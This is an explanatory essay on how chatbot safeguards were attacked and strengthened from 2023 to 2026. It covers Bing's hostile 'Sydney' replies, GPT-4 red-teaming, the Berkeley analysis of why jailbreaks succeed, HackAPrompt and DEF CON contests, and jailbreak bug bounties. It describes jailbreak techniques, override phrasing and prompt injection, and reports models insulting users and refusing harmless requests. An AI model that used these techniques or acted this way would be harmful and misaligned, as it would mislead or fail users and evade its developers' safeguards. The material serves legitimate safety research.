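A cap on conversation length is a safeguard outside the model. The software around the model counts the turns and ends the session at the limit, regardless of what the model has written. The cap requires no retraining, and users can't get around it by rewording their prompts. It also removed what Microsoft understood to be the cause of the trouble, because starting a new session deleted the text that had been pulling the replies off course. Microsoft could introduce the cap within days, while it still didn't understand the behaviour well. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love.

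Because the cap only limited the number of turns, it could not stop problems that arose within the first five. A person could still extract the hidden instructions in one or two messages, and a quarrel over film times could still turn nasty straight away.

The session limit stopped harmless conversations along with the bad ones. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* described the restricted chatbot as ineffective for technical work such as coding or formatting text, which usually takes several exchanges. Some users missed the old personality. Commenters on Reddit complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized her", according to a Verge report carried by TechYes. Microsoft acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back, both for searching and for talking to the chatbot.

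### What Microsoft had tested

Microsoft tested the chatbot extensively before the launch. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing*, the company began examining GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, in late summer 2022. Its testers worked with OpenAI to try to get harmful replies from the model without any added safeguards. A second team then attacked the Bing chatbot itself in many rounds, and other testers looked for faults without attacking it.

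Microsoft also built an automated test, which it described in April 2023. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results according to guidelines written for human reviewers. Microsoft refined those guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. The test could cover many conversations, but like the output filter, it depended on someone anticipating the type of harm. It is unclear how much of the test existed in February, since Microsoft kept expanding its tests during the preview.

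Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The Bing team made a weaker claim on 21 February, writing that long and intricate sessions were not something it would typically find with internal testing. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because an employee can talk to a chatbot for two hours without special equipment, as Roose did. But long sessions were rare, and a small team might not have held many of them. According to a copy of Microsoft's first-month figures in Mehdi's *The New Bing and Edge*, there were more than 45 million chats, at roughly three per session, or about 15 million sessions. If even 1% of those had run very long, as sessions could before the cap, there would have been about 150,000 long sessions, far more than any test team could hold by hand.

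OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly because reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TechYes. If so, Microsoft knew at launch that odd replies were likely, even if it hadn't foreseen their form.

### The complaints from India

A more specific warning had come on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release. A user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sidney had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, saw in the thread all the misbehaviour that testers had met in February.

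Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Matsakis (2023) in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what the complaint was about.

Mollman could not independently confirm that the quoted replies were genuine. But the November date makes a hoax unlikely, since nobody outside the trials would have known then what to imitate. Microsoft also confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had at first claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

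It is less certain how closely the Indian chatbot resembled the one Microsoft launched. The company said at first that the trials had used "earlier models". Much later, Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, drawing on a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft had first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it. Microsoft has said that the board reviews models before their first release, under procedures dating from 2021, and that GPT-4 went through this review. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the Indian test. This does not establish that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, though the replies read very much like those of February.

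The reports are therefore right on the main point. Evidence of the hostile behaviour was on Microsoft's website eleven weeks before the launch, and the people responsible for the chatbot overlooked it. Scott may still have been partly right about the limits of laboratory testing, because in India, too, users noticed the problem and Microsoft's testers did not. But a small regional trial would have been enough to reveal the problem to the team if someone on it had read the complaints.

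## GPT-4 and the limits of refusal training, from March 2023

The natural remedy for ChatGPT's weaknesses was more refusal training and more attacks by testers before release, both of which OpenAI already used. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a good test of that remedy. OpenAI had months to work on the model and paid outside specialists to attack it. By the time of release, OpenAI could also learn from more than three months of ChatGPT jailbreaks.

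### The work before release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report includes a system card, a long account of the model's risks. OpenAI says on its website that it spent six months making the model safer.

More than 50 experts tested GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, in the Financial Times. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, which for 50 people would total 500 to 2,000 hours. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour for the work.

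While testing GPT-4, Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got it to suggest a new nerve agent. OpenAI then collected more training data to teach it to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. Lauren Kahn examined how the model might help with a cyberattack on military systems. She and other security testers saw its replies become considerably safer during the months of testing. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, tried hard to make it argue for conversion therapy, but it resisted.

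The testers were unrepresentative of the public. OpenAI acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that how it recruited them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, told Murgia that the model sometimes gave prejudiced opinions about particular groups.

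OpenAI also refined the refusal training, because after ordinary RLHF GPT-4 still sometimes answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. An early version would outline how to make a bomb but declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI wrote multiple-choice rubrics and had GPT-4 use them to sort replies into categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. During reinforcement learning, the model received extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be harmless. OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 didn't refuse those.

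OpenAI took most of the requests from users of its products, with their consent. It added prompts from its testers and had contractors try to get round the model's refusals, so that it could train on the results. OpenAI wrote that data from the use of earlier models had helped it make GPT-4 less vulnerable to jailbreaks. ChatGPT's users therefore probably contributed to GPT-4's defences, although the company didn't say how much.

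OpenAI measured a large improvement. GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's rules on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. When given a standard set of sentence openings from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The 82% is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 had answered 20 out of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered about four. It is also an average over requests that OpenAI had chosen in advance, so it is weaker evidence of how the model handles persistent attackers.

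In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reproduced a working jailbreak and conceded that training on attempted jailbreaks "does not fully solve the problem". It explained that fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, but abilities acquired earlier, including writing harmful text, "remain latent". Erotic writing was a partial exception, since OpenAI had removed some of it from the original training text. The company recommended several layers of protection, including monitoring, and thought reliability would become critical as models grew more capable.

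### Broken within two days

Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, had a working jailbreak less than two days after GPT-4's release, according to Vice. Alex Albert, who ran JailbreakChat, told VentureBeat that he took inspiration from Kumar and devised his own jailbreak in about a day. He said the hard part was making it work for every type of question. Alex Polyakov, the head of the security company Adversa, broke the model in a couple of hours, according to SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of a Wired report. He eventually got it to write phishing emails and support violence.

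Still, Albert said that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 worked on GPT-4, and both he and Kumar found the new model harder to break. OpenAI also seems to have reacted to Kumar's prompts. When Vice ran them again a week after receiving them, one reply began with a bigoted claim about atheists but ended with a plea for tolerance.

At least one roleplay jailbreak still worked on GPT-4, although Albert told Vice that the model no longer allowed them at all. For *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt took one of the top-rated roleplay prompts from Albert's site in mid-April, and it worked on GPT-4 for 24 of the 32 harmful requests they tried.

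Aviv Ovadya, one of the experts who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, called red-teaming incredibly important but "far from sufficient". Albert thought outsiders kept finding new methods because 1,000 people writing jailbreaks would discover many more of them than 10 researchers in a laboratory could. If those 1,000 people worked two hours each, they would match the highest estimate of the time OpenAI's experts spent.

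### Two reasons why refusals fail

More testers would find more jailbreaks, but that doesn't explain why so many existed. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two causes, both arising from how developers train language models.

They called one cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, the library chatbot's developer trained it never to give away an ending, but a teacher asks it for a complete answer key to a quiz about a detective novel. The chatbot has learned to follow instructions, and the answer keys in its training text were complete, but it has also learned to withhold the murderer's name. It can't both complete the key and withhold the name, and the wording of the request may determine which it does.

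The conflict is visible in the mathematics. Reinforcement learning raises the expected score E[r(x, y)] that the reward model gives to replies, but developers usually add other terms. For InstructGPT, whose method Wei and colleagues took to be the basis of GPT-4's, the quantity to maximise was roughly

E[r(x, y)] − β · (distance between p and p₀) + γ · (success of p at predicting ordinary text).

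Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β and γ are weights the developer sets. The extra terms stop training from raising the score at the expense of fluent, sensible text. They also keep the model's behavior closer to what it was before it learned to refuse.

A simplified calculation shows how this can go wrong. Without the last term, the optimal p gives each reply a probability proportional to p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reward model scores refusals of a harmful request high enough to multiply the odds of a refusal by 1,000. If p₀ would refuse one time in ten, the trained model refuses more than 99% of the time. But if someone finds a wording that p₀ would refuse only once in 100,000 times, the same thousandfold increase in the odds brings the trained model's refusal rate to only about 1%.

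The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but its refusals from a much smaller set of examples, so it can do many things that its refusal training did not cover. Suppose all of the library's examples about endings were in English, and a reader asks in Welsh who committed the murder. The chatbot learned Welsh from the web, so it understands the question and answers it.

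GPT-4 could fail in this way in languages other than English. On a translated exam covering 57 subjects, it scored higher in Welsh, Latvian and Swahili than some leading earlier models did in English. But OpenAI had designed and tested the model's safeguards mainly in English, and it acknowledged that they had not been robustly tested in other languages.

### The Berkeley experiment

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to design new attacks. They tried 30 prompting methods, including some controls, on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Of their 32 harmful requests, 16 came from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and 16 from attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers made in 2022. These requests were difficult tests because the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training.

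The researchers labelled all 2,970 replies in this first round by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was on topic for the harmful request. They didn't score accuracy, though the answers often looked informative to them. They then ran the three best attacks on 317 more requests, written by GPT-4, that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They didn't look at these requests until they had collected the data, to avoid designing attacks to fit them.

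| How the request was sent | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 3% | 0% | 0%, by selection | 0%, by selection |
| With the best roleplay prompt from JailbreakChat | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| With the most effective combination of techniques | 94% | 84% | 93% | 89% |
| With whichever attack worked | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

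Developers have long since replaced the spring 2023 models behind these rates, so the pattern is of more lasting interest than the numbers. Most of the simple techniques worked on fewer than half of the requests, but combinations of them worked on nearly all. Simple techniques can combine in very many ways, so the researchers suspected that combinations might be the hardest attacks to defend against.

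There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful roleplay, and every roleplay attack on it failed. The training also made Claude refuse even a harmless request when it came inside one of these roleplay prompts. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other kind of attack still got an answer.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether two of their techniques worked for the reason they had given. In one, they replaced the phrase meant to create the conflict between objectives with a neutral one, and the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% (seven requests) to 6% (two), a drop that could be chance. When they reversed the instructions in the other technique, the rate fell from 25% (eight requests) to zero. This is better evidence that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of odd extra text.

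They could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models and training data private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific reasons for failure were not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers support for mismatched generalisation. It reports that jailbreak techniques that fail individually can work when combined, presumably because the combination is further from anything in the safety training.

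### Whether bigger models would fix it

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not be enough to make refusals reliable. Models had improved at most things as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, so it was reasonable to hope that refusals would improve too. But competing objectives, they pointed out, conflict because of what the training rewards. The formula above does not depend on the model's size, so a larger model trained in the same way has the same trade-off.

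The researchers tested mismatched generalisation by encoding harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, giving unclear replies 91% of the time and harmful ones only 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The weaker model was safer here because it was less able. The researchers expected this pattern to continue. GPT-4 couldn't reliably read requests in another simple cipher, but they guessed that GPT-5 might.

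Other attacks in the same experiment, however, worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate of the best roleplay prompt fell from 97% to 75%, and that of a second popular prompt fell from 97% to 50%. GPT-4 had gone through more safety work and was also more capable, so we can't tell which made the difference. On both models, at least one attack worked for every request.

The claim about scale alone therefore seems right but narrow, because no developer enlarges a model without also changing its safety training. Safeguards can also improve without a larger model. The steep fall in jailbreak success that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 in November 2023 happened within one family of models, apparently because OpenAI had added a safeguard. A more capable model might also be easier to protect if its developer could train it to use that capability to recognise harmful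 requests in unfamiliar forms.

Wei and colleagues recommended something similar. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode an encoded message will miss any harmful content in it. They also thought developers might have to bring human values into the first stage of training, instead of adding them afterwards, to remove the conflict between objectives altogether.

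People soon no longer had to devise jailbreaks themselves. Cade Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that in July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety showed that anyone could get around the leading chatbots' safeguards using attacks that a computer had found automatically.

### Ranking instructions by who wrote them

Developers kept using training as a safeguard after 2023, but they changed what they trained for. One change concerned whose instructions a model should follow. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system message, a set of standing instructions like those Microsoft gave the Bing chatbot.

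*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program in "kernel mode", with unrestricted access to the machine. A model could give an instruction in a stranger's web page as much weight as one from the company running the product. The paper proposed training models to recognise levels of privilege and to defer to the higher level when two instructions conflict. If a library's system message forbids spoilers and a reader types that the ban no longer applies, the model should follow the system message.

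Models distinguished between sources of instructions somewhat more than the comparison implies. Wei and colleagues had tested a roleplay prompt from JailbreakChat on GPT-4. It never worked as an ordinary user's message, but it worked for 53% of the harmful requests as a system message. GPT-4 evidently gave the system message more weight already, and this helped the attacker.

That result also points to a limit of the method. Ranking instructions protects a product from people who can only type into it, but it does much less when the attacker is a customer who writes the system message, or when a harmful request conflicts with no instruction. It is most clearly useful against prompt injection, because a stranger's text should carry less authority.

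Later work tried to make the ranking harder to override. A model processes text through many layers, and earlier methods marked a text's privilege only where it entered the model, with special tokens or an added signal. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposed feeding the signal into the intermediate layers as well, so that it would not fade. In its experiments, the system message and the user's instructions shared the top privilege level, and other data ranked below them. Because a user trying to jailbreak the model would have had the highest privilege, the method was a defence against injected text rather than against jailbreaks by users.

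According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers were deliberately training models to respect such rankings by August 2026. But this made correct labelling a security requirement, because text wrongly given a privileged label gains influence over the model.

### From refusing to answering safely

Another change was in how the model should handle risky requests. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to answer or refuse based on what the user seems to want. This works poorly for dual-use questions, which people ask for both good and bad reasons. Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot how the detective in a novel catches the murderer. She may be writing an essay or only halfway through the book, and a chatbot that can only answer or refuse has to guess which. A chatbot with more options could discuss how the author plants clues without naming the murderer, which would suit her in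 either case.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give replies of this kind, which it calls safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training. In the supervised stage, the model learns to reason over the written safety policies before it answers. For GPT-4, OpenAI had put its rules into rubrics for a separate grader, and the model had to learn the rules from the rewards. A model that can consult the rule itself has a better chance of applying it to requests unlike any in its training, where mismatched generalisation causes failures, but it still has to recognise that the rule applies.

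In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depends on the reply, not on a guess about the user. Unsafe content lowers the reward in proportion to its severity. Direct help raises it, and so does indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to do what the user wants. The objectives still compete, but the model can now earn reward for being helpful without doing everything the user asked.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model with standard refusal training. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use questions and more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe. The two models differed in more than their safety training, so OpenAI's controlled experiments, which had similar results, are better evidence for the method. OpenAI ran all of these evaluations itself, and the gains were mainly on ambiguous questions. They may not extend to determined attackers, who might be able to split a harmful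 task into questions whose answers each look safe.

Making mistakes less severe could still matter. If a jailbreak gets a model to give only general information instead of the detailed instructions it would once have given, the attacker gains less. Counting successes and failures, as Wei and colleagues did, would not show this improvement.

Other researchers adjust the model's internal activations while it writes. SafeSteer pushes these activations towards patterns associated with safe content for the type of request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a similar idea for a more cautious purpose. The model still refuses the same requests, but it also explains the refusal and offers a constructive alternative.

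*ALTSTEER* notes that training models to refuse unsafe requests has been the most common approach to their safety, but describes safety built on refusals as potentially "shallow and brittle". Models that use safe completions or the newer steering methods still need to withhold some things. In 2023, OpenAI argued for teaching models to refuse on practical grounds, because a model that turns down most harmful requests by itself leaves less for monitoring and classifiers to catch.

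## Bug bounties and red-team contests, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, users were trading jailbreaks in public. On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty, which software companies already used to get private reports of flaws. It ran the programme with Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties, and offered from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional discovery.

OpenAI's bug bounty didn't cover jailbreaks. Its list of exclusions, quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*, mentioned DAN by name. OpenAI also wouldn't pay for getting the model to write malicious code or explain how to do bad things, unless this also affected the security of its services. People could report these problems on a separate form, without a reward. This was a step back from the feedback contest at ChatGPT's launch, in which people could win credit for reporting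 harmful outputs.

OpenAI said on Bugcrowd's site that safety problems in a model were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often took substantial research to address, TechTarget reported.

### Why a jailbreak makes an awkward bug

Suppose a library's website lets any reader see what others have borrowed, because a programmer forgot to check who was logged in. Whoever finds the leak can show the library the page where it happens and reproduce it every time. The programmer adds the check and tests that it stops the leak. The library pays one person once, and few people would dispute that the leak was serious.

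A jailbreak of the library's chatbot is harder to fix. If a reader gets it to name the murderer, nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Training the model on the reader's prompt may make it refuse harmless requests, and because its replies vary, a single test can't confirm that the fix worked.

Jailbreaks are hard to count as bugs. If a developer blocks a prompt and a second user gets it to work again by changing a few words, she has either found a new bug or shown that the developer never fixed the old one. The people running a bounty program have to decide which, because they pay by the bug. They also have to decide how much each bug is worth, even though the same output can affect people differently. The name of the murderer in a mystery novel, for example, may spoil the book for one reader and be common knowledge to another.

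So OpenAI had a reasonable case for excluding jailbreaks. Cost probably wasn't the main obstacle, since the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected would have cost $281,000 at the minimum reward of $200, though an open offer would have attracted many more. But the exclusion meant that OpenAI relied on goodwill for reports of a flaw peculiar to its own product, while it paid for reports of flaws that every software company has.

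### A crowd in Las Vegas

Developers were more willing to let the public attack their models at an organised event. In August 2023 several of them supplied models for a contest at DEF CON 31, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Rumman Chowdhury helped organise the contest. Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind in a White House account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*.

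The companies wanted many testers with varied approaches. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. But the White House had to persuade the companies to take part, and Sven Cattell, who founded the group that hosted the contest, said the agreements with them were more constraining than he would have liked. Comparing one company's model with another's was likely to be prohibited.

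Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked eight models, whose names the organisers hid. The 21 challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number, getting a model to claim that it was sentient, and getting it to invent a law. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the participants included 220 community college students and exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted a conversation for judging when they thought they had succeeded.

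ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* gives the results for 2,702 submissions. The judges accepted 76% of those that claimed to show faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false statements about the law. More than half of the attempts to get hidden card numbers or administrator rights succeeded. Attempts to get unethical answers succeeded less often. In 24% of them a model rated one group of people as less valuable than another, and in 20% it excused a human rights violation such as forced child labour.

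Most of this wasn't jailbreaking, because getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake doesn't bypass a safeguard. The rates are also weak evidence of how often an attack works, since people chose which conversations to submit and presumably picked the more successful ones.

The judges couldn't always agree on what counted as a failure. One participant got a model to state that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and a bounty program would have had to decide whether to pay for that. Some judges thought the statement was about the usefulness of medicine, but Chowdhury thought it did rank people, since who gets to be a doctor is not decided at random.

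The accounts of which techniques worked seem to conflict. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists roleplay and requests for stories among the successful strategies. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted well-known roleplay tricks, and that telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Perhaps new roleplay prompts worked where well-known ones failed. A doctoral student told CyberScoop that he got one model to praise the Holocaust by asking it to play an actor in a musical. The models also varied a lot, since some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had added extra layers of protection.

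Both accounts describe only types of attack that researchers already knew about. The most reliable method was to ask a question based on a false claim. Ouyang and colleagues had found that InstructGPT was vulnerable to such questions in 2022, and Anthropic's staff had described roleplay attacks the same year.

The crowd did bring new subjects. Carlos Moreno, who runs a cultural organisation in Tulsa, asked about William H. Murray, an early Oklahoma politician. The model praised Murray's support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist segregation laws. A tester in San Francisco probably wouldn't have thought of that question. A German student who finished in the top ten found that the models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

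### HackAPrompt

The other large contest of 2023 took place online and dealt more directly with prompts that override instructions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for prizes worth $37,500. OpenAI was one of the 13 sponsors.

The organisers set ten challenges modelled on real applications. In each, a model had instructions to do a job, such as translating a sentence, and the player's text was inserted into those instructions. The player had to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. This is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, but a computer could judge every attempt, so people did not have to argue over whether one had succeeded.

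Players could choose among GPT-3, ChatGPT and an open model called Flan-T5. The score for a successful prompt was

difficulty × (a constant − length of the prompt),

and it doubled if the model was ChatGPT, which had been harder to fool in trials. In the organisers' example, with a constant of 10,000, a prompt of 500 tokens that beat ChatGPT at difficulty 3 earned 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. They penalised length because some developers were by then limiting the length of inputs or conversations as a defence, as Microsoft had with Bing.

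The organisers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their challenges were robust. Players solved nine of the ten within a few days. No one solved the last, which allowed only emojis as input and may have no solution.

| Where the prompts came from | Prompts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Practice page | 560,161 | 7.7% |
| Entries for the leaderboard | 41,596 | 83.2% |

The contest's success rate is therefore about 8% across all attempts, but about 83% across the attempts people chose to submit. The DEF CON percentages are also based on what people chose to submit.

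HackAPrompt produced an attack that its organisers believed was new, which they called Context Overflow. ChatGPT tended to add text after the target phrase, which spoiled the answer. One team found that a very long prompt left the model no room to add anything, and this raised scores considerably despite the penalty on length. I'm wary of making much of it as a jailbreak, because it mainly solved a problem the contest had created, and someone seeking forbidden information wouldn't mind extra text after the answer.

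Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the attacks into 29 techniques, most of them from earlier research. They concluded that defences written into the prompt don't work, and that having a second model check the first one's output isn't foolproof. They suspected the problem might be impossible to solve, writing that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain". They also found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reproduce a bug before paying for it.

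They then published the whole collection without first giving the companies a period of private access. They reasoned that many working jailbreaks were already online and that a harmless phrase could not hurt anyone. Developers took a very different view of publication once they began paying for jailbreaks that could cause harm.

### Larger contests and stricter definitions

*To Err is AI* (2024) describes how the organisers of the DEF CON contest returned in August 2024 and asked for "flaw reports" on OLMo, an openly available model. To settle what counts as a failure, they defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope set out in the model's documentation. In two days 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

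This gives the judges something to check a report against. It also makes the number of flaws depend on how much the organisers promise in the documentation, and they had deliberately promised more than any model could deliver. A company that used the same rule to decide which reports to pay for could save money by promising very little.

By 2025 the contests were much bigger. In a month-long event with the UK's AI Security Institute, the competition host Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave while acting as agents, able to carry out tasks as well as talk. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

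### Paying for one kind of jailbreak

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered thousands of times as much for a single jailbreak, provided that it is universal and concerns weapons. In August 2024, Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty with HackerOne, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it held an eight-level public challenge against its new classifiers, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Another invitation-only round in May 2025 offered up to $25,000. Anthropic has since kept a standing, application-only programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

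OpenAI followed in July 2025 with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. It launched the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) in September and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) the following April. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 programme into a permanent private one and doubled the reward.

| Announced | Model | What one prompt must do | Reward |
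|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex | Get answers to five biology questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Defeat OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

These rules avoid most of the difficulties OpenAI had raised in 2023. OpenAI chose the questions in advance, so nobody has to argue about severity afterwards. In the first three rounds, the full reward went only to the first person to succeed, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether two similar prompts were one bug or two. The prompt had to work from a fresh conversation. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, it also had to get past the model's refusals without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

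In 2025 OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. It dropped that prize for GPT-5.5 but still allowed smaller awards for partial success. This is a pity, because a patient attacker could presumably do as much damage with five prompts as with one.

The rules exclude from the main reward any narrow jailbreak that gets a detailed answer to one dangerous question, and any universal jailbreak for some other subject. OpenAI also limited the time to apply in the early rounds. People had twelve days to apply to test ChatGPT agent, for example.

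### What OpenAI still excludes

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems its ordinary security bounty didn't cover. It pays for prompt injections that hijack someone's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions or bans. A reported hijacking has to work at least half the time, which is one way to deal with the randomness of model outputs.

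General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI gives the examples of getting a model to be rude or to repeat something that a search engine would easily find. Testing for capability gain in this way is sensible and would have ruled out much of what people got from DAN, but it doesn't explain why a jailbreak that produces working malware should have no standing route to a reward. As it did three years earlier, OpenAI wants bugs it can fix one at a time. It may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

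### Nowhere to send a jailbreak

Researchers outside these programmes can struggle to get developers' attention. Futurism reported that when two academics, Michael Fire and Lior Rokach, told leading developers about a universal jailbreak, some didn't reply and others said their bounty programmes didn't cover it.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) makes the fullest case that this is typical. Rich Barton-Cooper has found and reported universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and others. Both would gain from better terms for testers, but much of their argument rests on developers' published rules.

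Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever programmes they had for reporting flaws. Google gave much the same reason as OpenAI had in 2023, that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

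Google suggests that people use the reporting tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark a reply as unsafe but couldn't describe the method used to get it or find out whether anyone had acted on the report. SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

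Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from replying, because a company's record of a danger makes negligence easier to prove later. They show that such a fear would be rational, and that OpenAI for a time supported a bill limiting developers' liability. They don't show that it explains any particular failure to reply, and outsiders can't tell whether the cause is fear or understaffing.

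### Silence as a condition of payment

People accepted into the biology programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, reply, finding and communication. Anthropic forbids participants in its weapons programme to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to warn the other companies.

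In its four biology announcements, OpenAI never says why it requires secrecy. The obvious reason is that criminals could use a working jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy that never ends. In ordinary software security, a researcher usually keeps quiet for a few months while the company repairs the flaw, and then publishes. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign away the right to publish in order to report a flaw, especially when the company may not pay.

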